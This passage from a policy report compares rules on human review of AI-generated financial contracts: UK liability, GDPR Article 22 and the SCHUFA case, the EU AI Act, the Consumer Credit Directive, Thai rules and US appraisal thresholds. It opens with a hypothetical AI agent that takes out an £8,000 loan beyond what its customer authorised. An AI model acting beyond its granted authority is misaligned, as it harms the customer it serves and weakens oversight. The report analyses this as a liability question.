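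The provider has the weakest position. Arranging loans is likely to count as credit broking, so the provider would need authorisation, and one of its senior managers would have to show that it had tested the agent and built in working limits. Under the two-part test Pinsent Masons describes, the customer authorised the agent to borrow, but this loan fell outside what the customer had allowed. The law firm thinks the company that deployed the agent may then have to take some responsibility. Pinsent Masons is predicting what regulators might propose, and a court today could decide otherwise.

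The lender's share depends on what it knew or should have checked. The FCA expects the lender to find out what a customer's agent may do, but Mills found no standard way in the UK for an agent to prove its authority. The lender might see only a valid application for £8,000. A message asking the customer to confirm the amount and rate would very likely have exposed the mistake.

Mills expects uncertainty about liability to lead to many requests for customer confirmation. A firm that cannot tell who would be liable for the actions of another company's agent will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step. Human review would then have no threshold, and a £50 loan would need the same confirmation as an £8,000 one.

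The customer could also end up paying. If the instruction was only to "find me a loan for a new boiler", borrowing £8,000 at 14% may have been within the agent's authority, and the customer would have to show that the provider or lender had failed in some other duty. Recovering the money would be harder still if the agent was a general-purpose chatbot from an unauthorised company. Mills reports that about 26% of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

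Punishing the responsible manager would not repay the customer. A manager who took reasonable steps may face no penalty, even though the firm still owes the customer compensation.

### Responsibility for the process or review of each contract

Officials from the Bank of England and the FSB have argued that human review of individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI. The trade publication Risk.net reported their view in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

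This approach can prevent errors that reviewing individual contracts might miss. Suppose an AI system drafts 200,000 loan agreements and sets a fee £12 too high in each. Customers lose £2.4 million in total, but no single agreement looks alarming or comes near a value threshold. A reviewer who reads a few of the largest agreements may well miss the error, while a manager responsible for the process has a reason to test the fee calculation before the first agreement goes out. Mills adds that reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right information or show automation bias.

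The number of transactions is another difficulty. Mills cites the Chinese payment service Alipay, which processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 50,000 full-time staff. This counts against reviewing every transaction, but if only one in a thousand exceeded the threshold, 50 reviewers could do the work. The FSB itself included human approval above a certain value in its draft controls for agents, so it evidently saw a use for checking some transactions individually.

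The main reply to the officials is that accountability takes effect after the loss. If an agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster, the firm may owe compensation, but the customer could miss a mortgage payment while waiting for it. A small firm might fail before it paid everyone. A review threshold would require prior approval, giving a person the chance to stop the payment before the money leaves the account.

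Supporters of the British approach can answer that accountability also changes behaviour before anything goes wrong, since a manager who expects to be held responsible will set sensible limits. Mills similarly argues that personal accountability discourages firms from treating fines as a cost of growth. Accountability works best when the FCA can trace a loss to a manager's decision, which Mills expects to become harder as agents gain autonomy.

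Firms may also set their limits too high because they do not bear the whole loss. If reviewing a loan costs a lender £20 and prevents, on average, £10 of losses to the lender and £25 to the customer, the review is worth doing, but the lender loses £10 on each review. The Consumer Duty is supposed to make the lender take the customer's £25 into account, but it will do so only if the lender thinks the FCA would notice if it didn't.

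The FCA could combine the two methods by requiring each firm to set a threshold, name the manager who chose it and record the reasons. A single figure set by the FCA would be easier to enforce, but it could weaken accountability for contracts below it. If the threshold were £10,000 and thousands of £9,000 loans went wrong, the manager could argue that the regulator had considered loans of that size safe to leave to an agent.

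## European rules that require human review by kind of decision

UK financial firms set their own limits for AI systems, but European Union law also requires human review for certain kinds of decision. If software refuses someone a loan, they have the same right to human review whether the loan was for €500 or €50,000.

Three EU laws tie human review to the kind of decision being made in finance and insurance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes about people. The AI Act sets design rules for AI systems that assess borrowers or price life and health insurance. The Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers ask a lender to reconsider. All three protect individuals, so they leave out most contracts between companies, however large.

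### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Automatically choosing which advert the applicant sees would not normally have a large enough effect.

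The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this right as a ban. It explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a company can breach Article 22 even if the person affected never invokes it. There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
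- the person has explicitly consented.

The exception in Article 22 of the GDPR that matters most for AI-generated contracts allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. An online lender can argue that it needs software to answer thousands of small applications a day. That argument is weaker for a bank that makes 50 mortgage loans a month and has staff who could read each application. Article 22 does not define "necessary", so a lender that relies on the exception takes some legal risk.

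A company that uses the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because it misclassified her parental leave as unemployment. She can explain the gap in her salary, challenge the refusal and ask for an employee to look at the case. The review comes after the decision and only if she asks, so it is not prior approval. Article 22 doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend on her case.

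Reviewing decisions only on request takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision. If a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications a year and each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees. If 2% of the applicants asked for a review, one employee could do the work. But some of the other 98% would have had a good case and not known they had the right to ask.

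Article 22 probably also applies when software grants a loan, since a loan agreement has legal effects. A borrower could then ask a person to review an interest rate that the software had set too high. Few borrowers will probably ask, because they have just received the money and may not know that they qualified for a better rate.

The rules are stricter for health data. An insurer may not base an automated decision on an applicant's medical history unless the applicant has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

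### When a credit score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, which makes it harder to say who made a lending decision. The CJEU faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other clients.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she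 appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. According to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, the case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment did not outlaw scoring. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*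 (2023), says the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

After this judgment, a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not by itself exempt the scoring company from Article 22. It is less clear how heavily the bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. The score almost certainly decides the outcome if employees approve only one in 100 low-scoring applicants, but it looks more like one factor among several if they approve 40 in 100.

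The same reasoning might extend to credit proposals that an AI system drafts and a person approves. If approvers accepted the system's recommendation for nearly every applicant, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. That would go further than the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a score passed from one company to another.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company that made the automated decision must provide human intervention. After the judgment, that may be the scoring company, whose employee could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but could not grant the loan.

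### Human oversight under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness or set credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Both entries cover only "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies.

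Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
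- stop the system safely.

Article 14 makes human review possible but does not require it for each loan, so a lender could have all these abilities in place and still let the system decide most loans without review. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, migration and border uses. EU legislators did not write a similar dual authorisation rule for mortgages.

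Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A bank could use a value threshold to help meet this duty, for example by having an employee approve every loan above €50,000 and check a sample of the smaller ones. The bank would choose that figure itself, as a British bank does under the Financial Conduct Authority's approach.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human reviewer is added. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines base the classification on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The table gives examples from the Commission's *Essential Services* page.

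| Area | High-risk uses | Uses outside these entries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring people for consumer loans and mortgages, including scores that an agency passes to a lender | Valuing collateral, monitoring existing loans, handling complaints, lending against a client's securities (margin credit) |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk, setting premiums | Handling health insurance claims, designing life insurance products |

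Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines treat bank accounts and mortgages as essential services, but not stock trading or premium credit cards. These distinctions have little to do with the amount of money involved. A system that scores people for €500 consumer loans is therefore high-risk, while one used only to lend clients €200,000 against their shares is not.

The exclusion of claims handling is harder to defend. A system that wrongly rejects a €20,000 claim for surgery may do more harm than one that sets a premium slightly too high. Article 22 of the GDPR would still normally cover the rejection if no person took part in the decision. Some American states have laws specifically about such denials.

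Annex III also leaves out much of the work of making contracts. If a person approves a loan and an AI system then drafts the agreement, the system would probably fall outside the credit entry because it has not assessed the borrower, even if it inserted a ruinous default fee. In healthcare, the list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so a hospital's AI agent that negotiates the price of surgical gloves would not come under that entry.

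### The delay to December 2027

Article 14 does not yet apply to these credit and insurance systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. Legislators postponed the date mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

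Many systems already on the market by that date will stay exempt, because the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 14, and the supplier could keep selling the same model to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private lenders and insurers have no such deadline.

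Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. It may also be hard to tell when a design has changed significantly. A supplier that retrains its system on newer loan data might describe this as maintenance, even if the system then rejects different applicants. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the age of the system.

### The right to a review of a consumer loan

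The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives consumers the right to ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and let the consumer respond. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision on the loan. These rules apply from 20 November 2026 through each member state's laws.

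This right covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR because the automated processing only has to be part of the assessment. A bank employee who considers a credit score and then refuses the loan has made a human decision, so Article 22 may not apply to the bank, but the borrower can still ask for a review under the directive. The directive also places the duty on the lender, which can grant the loan, so it avoids the awkward remedy left by the SCHUFA judgment.

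The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000, and it also covers larger unsecured loans to renovate a home. Loans secured on a home come under separate EU rules. The right to a review therefore generally applies only up to the €100,000 limit, whereas a review threshold would require review above a set amount. Someone who borrows €120,000 without security to buy a boat would have to rely on the GDPR.

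The limit makes sense for a law about ordinary household borrowing, but it would be a poor model for a rule meant to prevent the largest losses, because the biggest loans would go without review.

### The UK's looser version of Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The official UK text of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), still marked the new articles as not yet in force in late January 2026. *Automated individual decision-making*, an undated reference page, describes Article 22 as already repealed in the UK.

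EU law bans significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The new UK articles generally allow them if the company provides safeguards. A British lender that uses ordinary financial data would no longer have to show that automation was necessary for the contract, but it would have to tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The human review would still take place after the decision, at the applicant's request.

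The UK keeps a tighter restriction for sensitive information such as health data. An insurer that wanted software alone to decide life insurance applications from medical records would usually need the applicant's explicit consent. Without consent, the decision would have to meet a substantial public interest test and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The new articles also define a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Clicking "approve" on 300 loans an hour would probably not count as meaningful. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what counts.

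Ministers can also add to the safeguards, which comes close to letting them set a review threshold. They could perhaps require an employee to check any automated loan above £25,000 before the borrower signs. Such a rule would cover only decisions about individuals based on personal data, so it would not normally apply to a £5 million loan to a company.

### Thailand's list of banking functions

Thailand's central bank also bases its rule on the kind of decision, but its list is not limited to consumers, according to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026). By Kang's own reading, the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk requires human participation or oversight whenever a firm uses AI for "strategic functions", which include approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. Kang, who works for the technology company DoiT International, mentions no minimum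 sum.

The list would be unworkable if read literally as requiring prior approval, because a bank cannot have an employee approve every €5 transfer. The words "or oversight" probably solve this problem by allowing a bank to let software approve transfers while staff monitor the results and stop the software if something goes wrong. But the bank could then oversee a €5 million transfer the same way, without anyone having to look at it before the money left.

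In a paper on AI systems that write software for banks, Kang proposes that a person approve any AI-written change to code that controls a strategic function. If an AI system were to change the minimum score for a loan, a person would approve the plan before the system wrote the code and check the evidence before the bank used the code. One review could prevent thousands of bad loans, but it would not catch an unusual contract that the software handled badly even though the code worked as intended.

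### A €2,000 loan and a €2 million credit facility

Suppose a bank's AI system makes two agreements without human involvement. It lends a nurse €2,000 to repair her car, and it grants a furniture manufacturer a credit facility that lets the company borrow up to €2 million. In both cases the system assesses the borrower, sets the interest rate, drafts the contract and accepts it for the bank. The table compares the existing rules with a hypothetical value threshold of €50,000.

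| Rule | The nurse's €2,000 loan | The company's €2 million facility |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review if she asks | No review |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Review if she asks | No review |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Staff must be able to override the system, but need not review this loan | No requirement under the credit entry |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, for a UK bank | Review if she asks | No review |
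| Bank of Thailand policy, for a Thai bank | Human participation or oversight | Human participation or oversight |
| Value threshold of €50,000 | No review | Review before the contract binds |

The European rules and the value threshold give opposite results. Under the European rules, the nurse can get a review because the decision affects her as an individual, but the company gets none, even though the bank could lose a thousand times as much. If the company's owner guaranteed the debt personally and the system also scored her, the GDPR might give her a right to human review of the decision about her, but not of the whole facility.

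Lawmakers had a reason to treat the two borrowers differently. A manufacturer that borrows €2 million probably has an accountant and can negotiate with other banks. The nurse may have no other offer and no idea why the software refused her or charged her more. But that reasoning concerns fairness to the borrower and doesn't address the risk to the bank's depositors and shareholders if the AI system misreads the manufacturer's accounts and lends to a company that is about to fail.

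The difference also matters when a small error repeats. Suppose the system sets interest rates three percentage points too high. If the manufacturer borrows the full €2 million for a year, it overpays €60,000. If the bank makes 1,000 loans like the nurse's and the balances stay the same for a year, those borrowers also overpay €60,000 in total, or €60 each. Under the value threshold, a reviewer would check the manufacturer's contract but none of the small loans. Under the European rules, any of the 1,000 borrowers could ask for a review, but few would notice a €60 overcharge. A borrower's right to a review covers only their own loan, but an employee who traced one complaint to its cause could correct every loan.

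## US property appraisals and their value and complexity thresholds

American banking rules already require a human expert for some transactions, depending on their size and, to a lesser extent, their complexity. When a bank lends more than a set amount against a house or other building, a state-licensed or state-certified appraiser must estimate the property's value. For smaller loans the bank can use a cheaper estimate, which software may largely produce. This is the closest existing model for the proposal, because regulators set the amounts and have had to defend them in public. It is only an analogy, since the appraiser values the property and does not review the terms of the loan.

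### Why the law requires an appraiser

A mortgage lender expects to recover its money by selling the property if the borrower stops paying. Suppose a bank lends up to 80% of a home's value, and someone values a $350,000 house at $385,000. The bank can then lend $308,000, which is 88% of the house's actual value, and it loses much of its protection against falling prices and the cost of a forced sale.

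Errors of this kind contributed to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 savings and loan associations, lenders that specialised in home mortgages, failed. Inflated appraisals were one cause, alongside high interest rates, speculative lending and fraud, and taxpayers covered most of the losses. Congress responded with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA). According to the Federal Register's *Real Estate Appraisals* (2018), Title XI of the Act requires written appraisals that follow uniform standards, from people who have proved their competence and whose conduct is supervised. The federal government had its own money at stake because it insures bank deposits and guarantees many mortgages.

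In 1992 Congress allowed the banking agencies to exempt transactions at or below a threshold if they first determine in writing that the threshold does not threaten the safety and soundness of financial institutions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also required the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to agree that the threshold gives home buyers reasonable protection. The CFPB reviewed the current residential threshold under this test.

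Appraisals are therefore required by default, and the agencies have to justify each exemption. A regulator that copied this approach for AI-generated contracts would require human review of all of them, then exempt those it could show to be safe.

### The current thresholds

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation apply the rules to banks. The table shows the OCC's thresholds as of August 2026, from the eCFR's *Appraisals required; transactions requiring a State certified or licensed appraiser*. A certified appraiser has a higher qualification than a licensed one.

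| Type of loan | Bank needs an appraisal | Appraiser must be certified |
|---|---|---|
| Residential, secured on one property with one to four homes | Above $400,000 | From $1 million, or above $400,000 if the appraisal is complex |
| Commercial property | Above $500,000 | Above $500,000 |
| Business loan that the borrower will not repay mainly from property sales or rent | Above $1 million | Above $1 million |

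The eCFR's *Subpart C—Appraisals* defines the value of a loan transaction as the amount lent, not the price of the property. A $380,000 loan towards a $900,000 house is therefore below the threshold. When a bank buys a pool of mortgages, it measures each one separately, so 1,000 mortgages of $300,000 would all be below the threshold even though they total $300 million. A similar threshold for AI-generated contracts would be easy to apply, but it would not catch an error that the system had repeated in every contract.

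Many loans are exempt regardless of size, including those that a government agency insures and those that qualify for sale to a government-sponsored company such as Fannie Mae, which has its own valuation standards. The thresholds therefore matter most for mortgages that banks keep. The OCC can still require an appraisal for any loan if it has concerns about safety and soundness. A bank that breaks the rules risks fines and orders to stop, and its staff can lose their positions, but the enforcement provision does not cancel the loan.

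Credit unions have a different regulator and, for commercial property, a different threshold. The National Credit Union Administration raised the threshold from $250,000 to $1 million in July 2019, PolicyRisk reports. Its board approved the change by a 2–1 vote, according to Regulatory Report. A $700,000 loan on the same shop could therefore need an appraisal at a bank but not at a credit union. Critics of sector-by-sector thresholds object to this kind of mismatch.

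A much lower threshold applies to certain "higher-priced" mortgages, whose interest rates are well above the market average. Above it, the lender must obtain a written appraisal based on a visit inside the home. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce dollar thresholds for smaller loan exemption from appraisal requirements* (2026) covers the latest annual adjustment. Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026) reports that the exemption threshold will rise from $34,200 to $35,500 on 1 January 2027, in line with consumer prices. The interest rate, a term of the contract, thus helps determine whether a person must visit the property. Software could apply a similar trigger to AI-generated loan agreements without judging whether they were unusual.

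### The lighter check below the thresholds

When a loan is exempt from appraisal because it is below a threshold, the bank must still obtain an "evaluation", which estimates the property's market value but does not have to follow the uniform appraisal standards. A bank employee without an appraiser's licence can prepare one, often with an automated valuation model (AVM), software that estimates a property's price from recent sales and other data. Under official guidance, the person responsible should be competent and independent of the transaction.

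An evaluation is cheaper and usually faster than an appraisal. In 2018 the agencies estimated that an outside firm charged between $500 and more than $1,500 to evaluate a commercial property, while an appraisal cost between $1,000 and more than $3,000. They also estimated that bank staff needed about 30 minutes less to review an evaluation than an appraisal. One respondent to the later residential proposal said evaluations took one to five days to deliver and appraisals took five to 21 days.

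Appraisers dislike the arrangement, and in *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026), the Appraisal Institute and four other professional bodies complain that evaluators have no official standards and face no disciplinary process. They add that the evaluator often works for the lender, which has a stake in the deal. Appraisers also have a stake, because they compete with evaluators for work. But a home buyer can report a careless appraiser to a state board, and no similar body takes complaints about a bank employee who misreads an AVM.

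The rules for appraisers are stricter about independence. An appraiser on the bank's staff must be separate from its lending, investment and debt collection work and have no stake in the property. The bank must also consider the appraiser's experience with the type of property, because a licence alone does not prove competence. A regulator could apply both requirements to people who review AI-generated contracts. A procurement manager whose bonus depended on closing deals quickly would fail the independence requirement.

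### What counts as complex

A residential appraisal is complex if "the property to be appraised, the form of ownership, or market conditions are atypical". This might include a house with its own vineyard, a flat in an unusual ownership scheme, or a home in a town whose only large employer has just closed. The definition does not list these examples, and the bank makes the final decision on whether an appraisal is complex.

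The bank may presume that an appraisal is not complex unless it has "readily available information" to the contrary. If a licensed appraiser finds something atypical during the work, the bank can ask a certified appraiser to approve and co-sign the appraisal, or hire one to complete it. A complexity threshold only works if somebody notices the complexity. These rules partly solve that problem, because the bank does not have to identify every atypical property in advance when a licensed appraiser will look at each one anyway and can pass it on.

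That safeguard applies only above the value threshold. Complexity affects who carries out the appraisal for residential loans between $400,000 and $1 million, but does not by itself make an appraisal mandatory for a smaller one. An unusual farmhouse with a $300,000 mortgage may get only an evaluation, although an AVM is likely to value it inaccurately because few similar houses have sold nearby. Official guidance encourages banks to order appraisals for riskier small loans, but leaves the choice to them.

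Making complexity a separate trigger for human review would be safer for AI-generated contracts, because a low-value contract with unusual terms would still go to a reviewer. But the firm would need some way to spot those terms before anyone had read the contract.

### Why the agencies raised the thresholds

The agencies raised the commercial threshold in 2018 and the residential one in 2019. Both had been $250,000 since 1994. The table shows the agencies' estimates of how much lending the changes would exempt from appraisal. The commercial estimates come from a database of property sales. The residential estimates cover mortgages that banks made in 2017, excluding those sold to government-sponsored companies or insured by the government.

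| | Commercial, 2018 | Residential, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $250,000 to $500,000 | $250,000 to $400,000 |
| Share of transactions exempt | 16.1% to 31.9% | 56% to 72% |
| Share of money exempt | 0.5% to 1.8% | 20% to 35% |

A value threshold appeals to regulators because it can exempt most loans while still covering most of the money. After the 2019 change, only 28% of the home loans still needed an appraisal, but they accounted for 65% of the money lent. The saving of effort was smaller in commercial lending, where about 68% of transactions still needed an appraisal.

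Inflation was a large part of the agencies' case. According to the Federal Register's *Real Estate Appraisals* (2019), a house that sold for $250,000 in 1994 would have sold for between about $621,000 and $644,000 in March 2019, depending on the price index. The agencies chose $400,000 because the same house would have sold for close to that at the bottom of the market in 2011, and they reasoned that a bank could be exposed to another fall in prices. They used a similar method for commercial property but allowed for some growth since its low point in 2010, and set that threshold at $500,000. They rejected $750,000 because it was near the peak of a volatile market and such loans could be too large for small banks.

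The agencies also found that the rate at which banks wrote off home loans did not rise after the previous threshold increase, from $100,000 to $250,000 in 1994, and stayed fairly stable until the end of 2007. It rose sharply from 2008 to 2013, which the agencies blamed mainly on weak lending standards before the financial crisis. For commercial property, they found that faulty valuations had not been a material cause of losses on loans of $250,000 or less since 1994, and that large construction projects had been riskier.

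Some respondents asked the agencies to compare individual loans made with appraisals to those made with evaluations. The write-off rate covered all home loans, including large ones that still needed appraisals, so it could have masked higher losses on small loans. The agencies relied on the overall rate and on their experience of examining banks.

The agencies also found that large lenders had obtained appraisals for 74% of the home loans of $250,000 or less that they kept, even though the rules did not require it. The agencies took this as a sign that banks were cautious. It also means that many of the loans in the loss record had received the full human check, so low losses do not show that the lighter check works as well.

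The savings were small enough that even a slight increase in losses could outweigh them. The 2019 change exempted an estimated 214,000 loans a year, worth $68 billion. If using an evaluation instead of an appraisal saved $100 a loan, the lowest estimate that respondents gave, replacing all those appraisals would save about $21 million a year. Extra losses of 0.03% of the money lent would cancel that out, and a change that small would be unlikely to show up in a national write-off rate. This calculation leaves out the value of faster loans, which may matter more to a buyer who risks losing a house to a rival bid.

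### Objections and replies

The agencies published the residential proposal in December 2018 and received more than 560 comments. Banks and state banking regulators mostly supported it, while appraisers and consumer groups mostly opposed it.

Opponents pointed out that $400,000 was well above the median house price in most of the country, and one counted only 17 metropolitan areas with a higher median. First-time and low-income buyers tend to buy cheaper homes, so the people least able to absorb a loss would be the most likely to go without an appraisal. The agencies replied that evaluations also protect buyers, that lenders must give borrowers a copy, and that the separate rule on higher-priced mortgages covers some of the riskiest loans. The CFPB accepted the threshold. But the opponents' objection would apply to any value threshold, since a small sum may be most of a customer's savings.

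A threshold that varied with local house prices would have partly answered this objection, but the agencies rejected it because it would create many different thresholds across the country and make the rules harder to follow.

Respondents also disagreed about whether there were enough appraisers. Banks described delays and high costs, especially in rural areas. Several appraisers denied there was a general shortage and blamed the low fees offered by appraisal management companies, which act as intermediaries for lenders. The agencies concluded that a higher threshold would probably make it quicker to find someone to value a property where appraisers were scarce.

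Congress had already created a narrower exemption for rural shortages in 2018. It lets a lender skip the appraisal on a rural property if the transaction is below $400,000, the lender generally keeps the loan, and it has contacted at least three appraisers without finding one available in a reasonable time. The agencies still require an evaluation. A similar exemption could suit a small clinic that could not find a specialist for a required review of an AI-generated contract. Such an exemption would be risky if firms could create the shortage themselves by offering reviewers too little pay.

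### The dispute over indexing and a $625,000 threshold

Banks have long wanted the residential threshold to rise automatically. In 2001 a trade group asked regulators to tie it to the largest mortgage that the government-sponsored enterprises would buy (Inside Mortgage Finance, *ACB Seeks Change on Appraisal Threshold*, 2001). In 2019 the agencies again refused to commit to automatic or scheduled increases, saying that they already reviewed their rules periodically and that the law required them to consider safety and obtain the CFPB's agreement before each increase.

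If the threshold is a fixed amount, more transactions need an appraisal as prices rise, and the 1994 figure lasted 25 years. Indexing the threshold to house prices raises it fastest during a boom, when an independent valuation may be most useful. Indexing to consumer prices, as the rule on higher-priced mortgages does, reduces that problem. For AI-generated contracts, an index would also not reflect changes in the technology, which could justify a higher threshold if the systems became more reliable or a lower one if they began to fail in new ways.

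On 13 March 2026, President Trump issued an order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, directing regulators to consider expanding the use of AI valuation tools and reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk transactions, such as small loans. The order did not itself change any threshold.

In August three trade associations asked the agencies to raise the residential threshold to $625,000 and index it every year. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026), they also considered the $1 million limit out of date and wanted regulators to adjust it or define factors that identify complex transactions. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, says the proposal would still require evaluations below the higher threshold.

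The appraisers opposed both changes in their letter of 1 September, although they gave the bankers' figure as $650,000. They asked the agencies to study the effects of the 2019 increase before making another. They also argued that if some expensive homes are simple to value, regulators should examine the complexity and risk of the work instead of just raising the dollar threshold. The two sides are closer on this point than their letters suggest, since the bankers had offered a complexity test as one of their options.

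### A rule for the valuation software

Raising a threshold gives software more influence, because banks can use automated valuation models (AVMs) in evaluations. Some respondents to the residential proposal objected to exempting more loans before the agencies had written the AVM quality standards that Title XI required. Those standards did not take effect until October 2025.

They apply to mortgage lenders and to companies that turn mortgages into securities, as PolicyRisk's *Credit Union Forms Get Boring Renewal Stamp* notes. When these companies use an AVM to help decide on a mortgage secured on a borrower's main home, they must have policies and controls designed to:

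- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protect against manipulation of data;
- avoid conflicts of interest;
- test and review random samples;
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The rule sets no minimum loan size, required accuracy or number of samples. It makes the lender responsible for the model without requiring anyone to review each valuation. Suppose an AVM overvalues homes beside a busy railway by 10%. An employee who sees one estimate of $385,000 may find it plausible, but someone who compares 200 estimates with later sale prices is much more likely to notice the pattern, provided the sample includes enough homes near the railway.

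Testing an automated valuation model (AVM) is less useful for catching an error on a single unusual property. An AVM could be accurate on average and still badly misjudge a house with a cracked foundation, because the damage does not appear in its data. The rules on appraisals and AVMs therefore complement each other. A regulator could combine them for AI-generated contracts by requiring tests on a random sample of all contracts and individual review of the large or unusual ones. The tests would have to cover the contracts' other terms as well as their prices.

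Human appraisals are not always better than AVMs. One respondent to the residential proposal said AVMs predicted default better than appraisals did. Another said evaluations based on AVMs were generally more objective because knowledge of the agreed price did not skew them.

### When the appraiser already knows the price

An appraiser valuing a home for a purchase usually knows what the buyer has agreed to pay. According to the Federal Register, a respondent to the agencies' 2017 proposal on commercial property worried that access to the sales contract led to too many appraisals at or above the contract price. If so, a legally required review by a qualified and independent person can do little more than confirm a figure that someone else chose.

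Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $420,000 for a house that an appraiser would have valued at $405,000 without seeing the contract. Once the appraiser knows the price, she may give more weight to recent sales that support it. She also knows that a low valuation could stop the purchase and disappoint a lender who might hire her again. Because several values may be defensible, the contract can influence her even if she is honest.

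Few appraisals in American home sales come in below the agreed price. Appraisers may merely be confirming that price, but most buyers probably pay close to market value, so careful appraisals would often match the contract too. A fairer test would have other appraisers value the same homes without knowing the price. If they produced many more valuations below it, knowing the contract price probably influenced the original appraisers.

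People who review AI-generated contracts have a similar problem if they see the system's proposed price first. A bank could ask reviewers to estimate a fair price or interest rate before showing them the AI's figure, much as EthicAI suggested to the Financial Stability Board for critical cases. This would slow down review if done for every contract, but a bank could do it for a random sample and use the results to estimate its reviewers' detection rate, the share of serious errors they catch.

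## Approval limits on large payments and trades

A bank may have only seconds to stop a mistaken payment or trade, so banks and brokers combine human approval with warnings and automatic limits in their software. Such controls failed or were missing in three expensive cases: Citibank's accidental repayment of a Revlon loan in 2020, a share sale at Citigroup's London trading company in 2022, and a software fault at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. None of the systems was modern AI, so the cases are only analogies for AI-generated contracts, but they are useful because courts and regulators established in detail what people saw on their screens and what the software let through.

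### The Revlon payment that three people approved

In 2020 Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August five lenders were exchanging their share for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million. The remaining principal of $894 million was not due for another three years.

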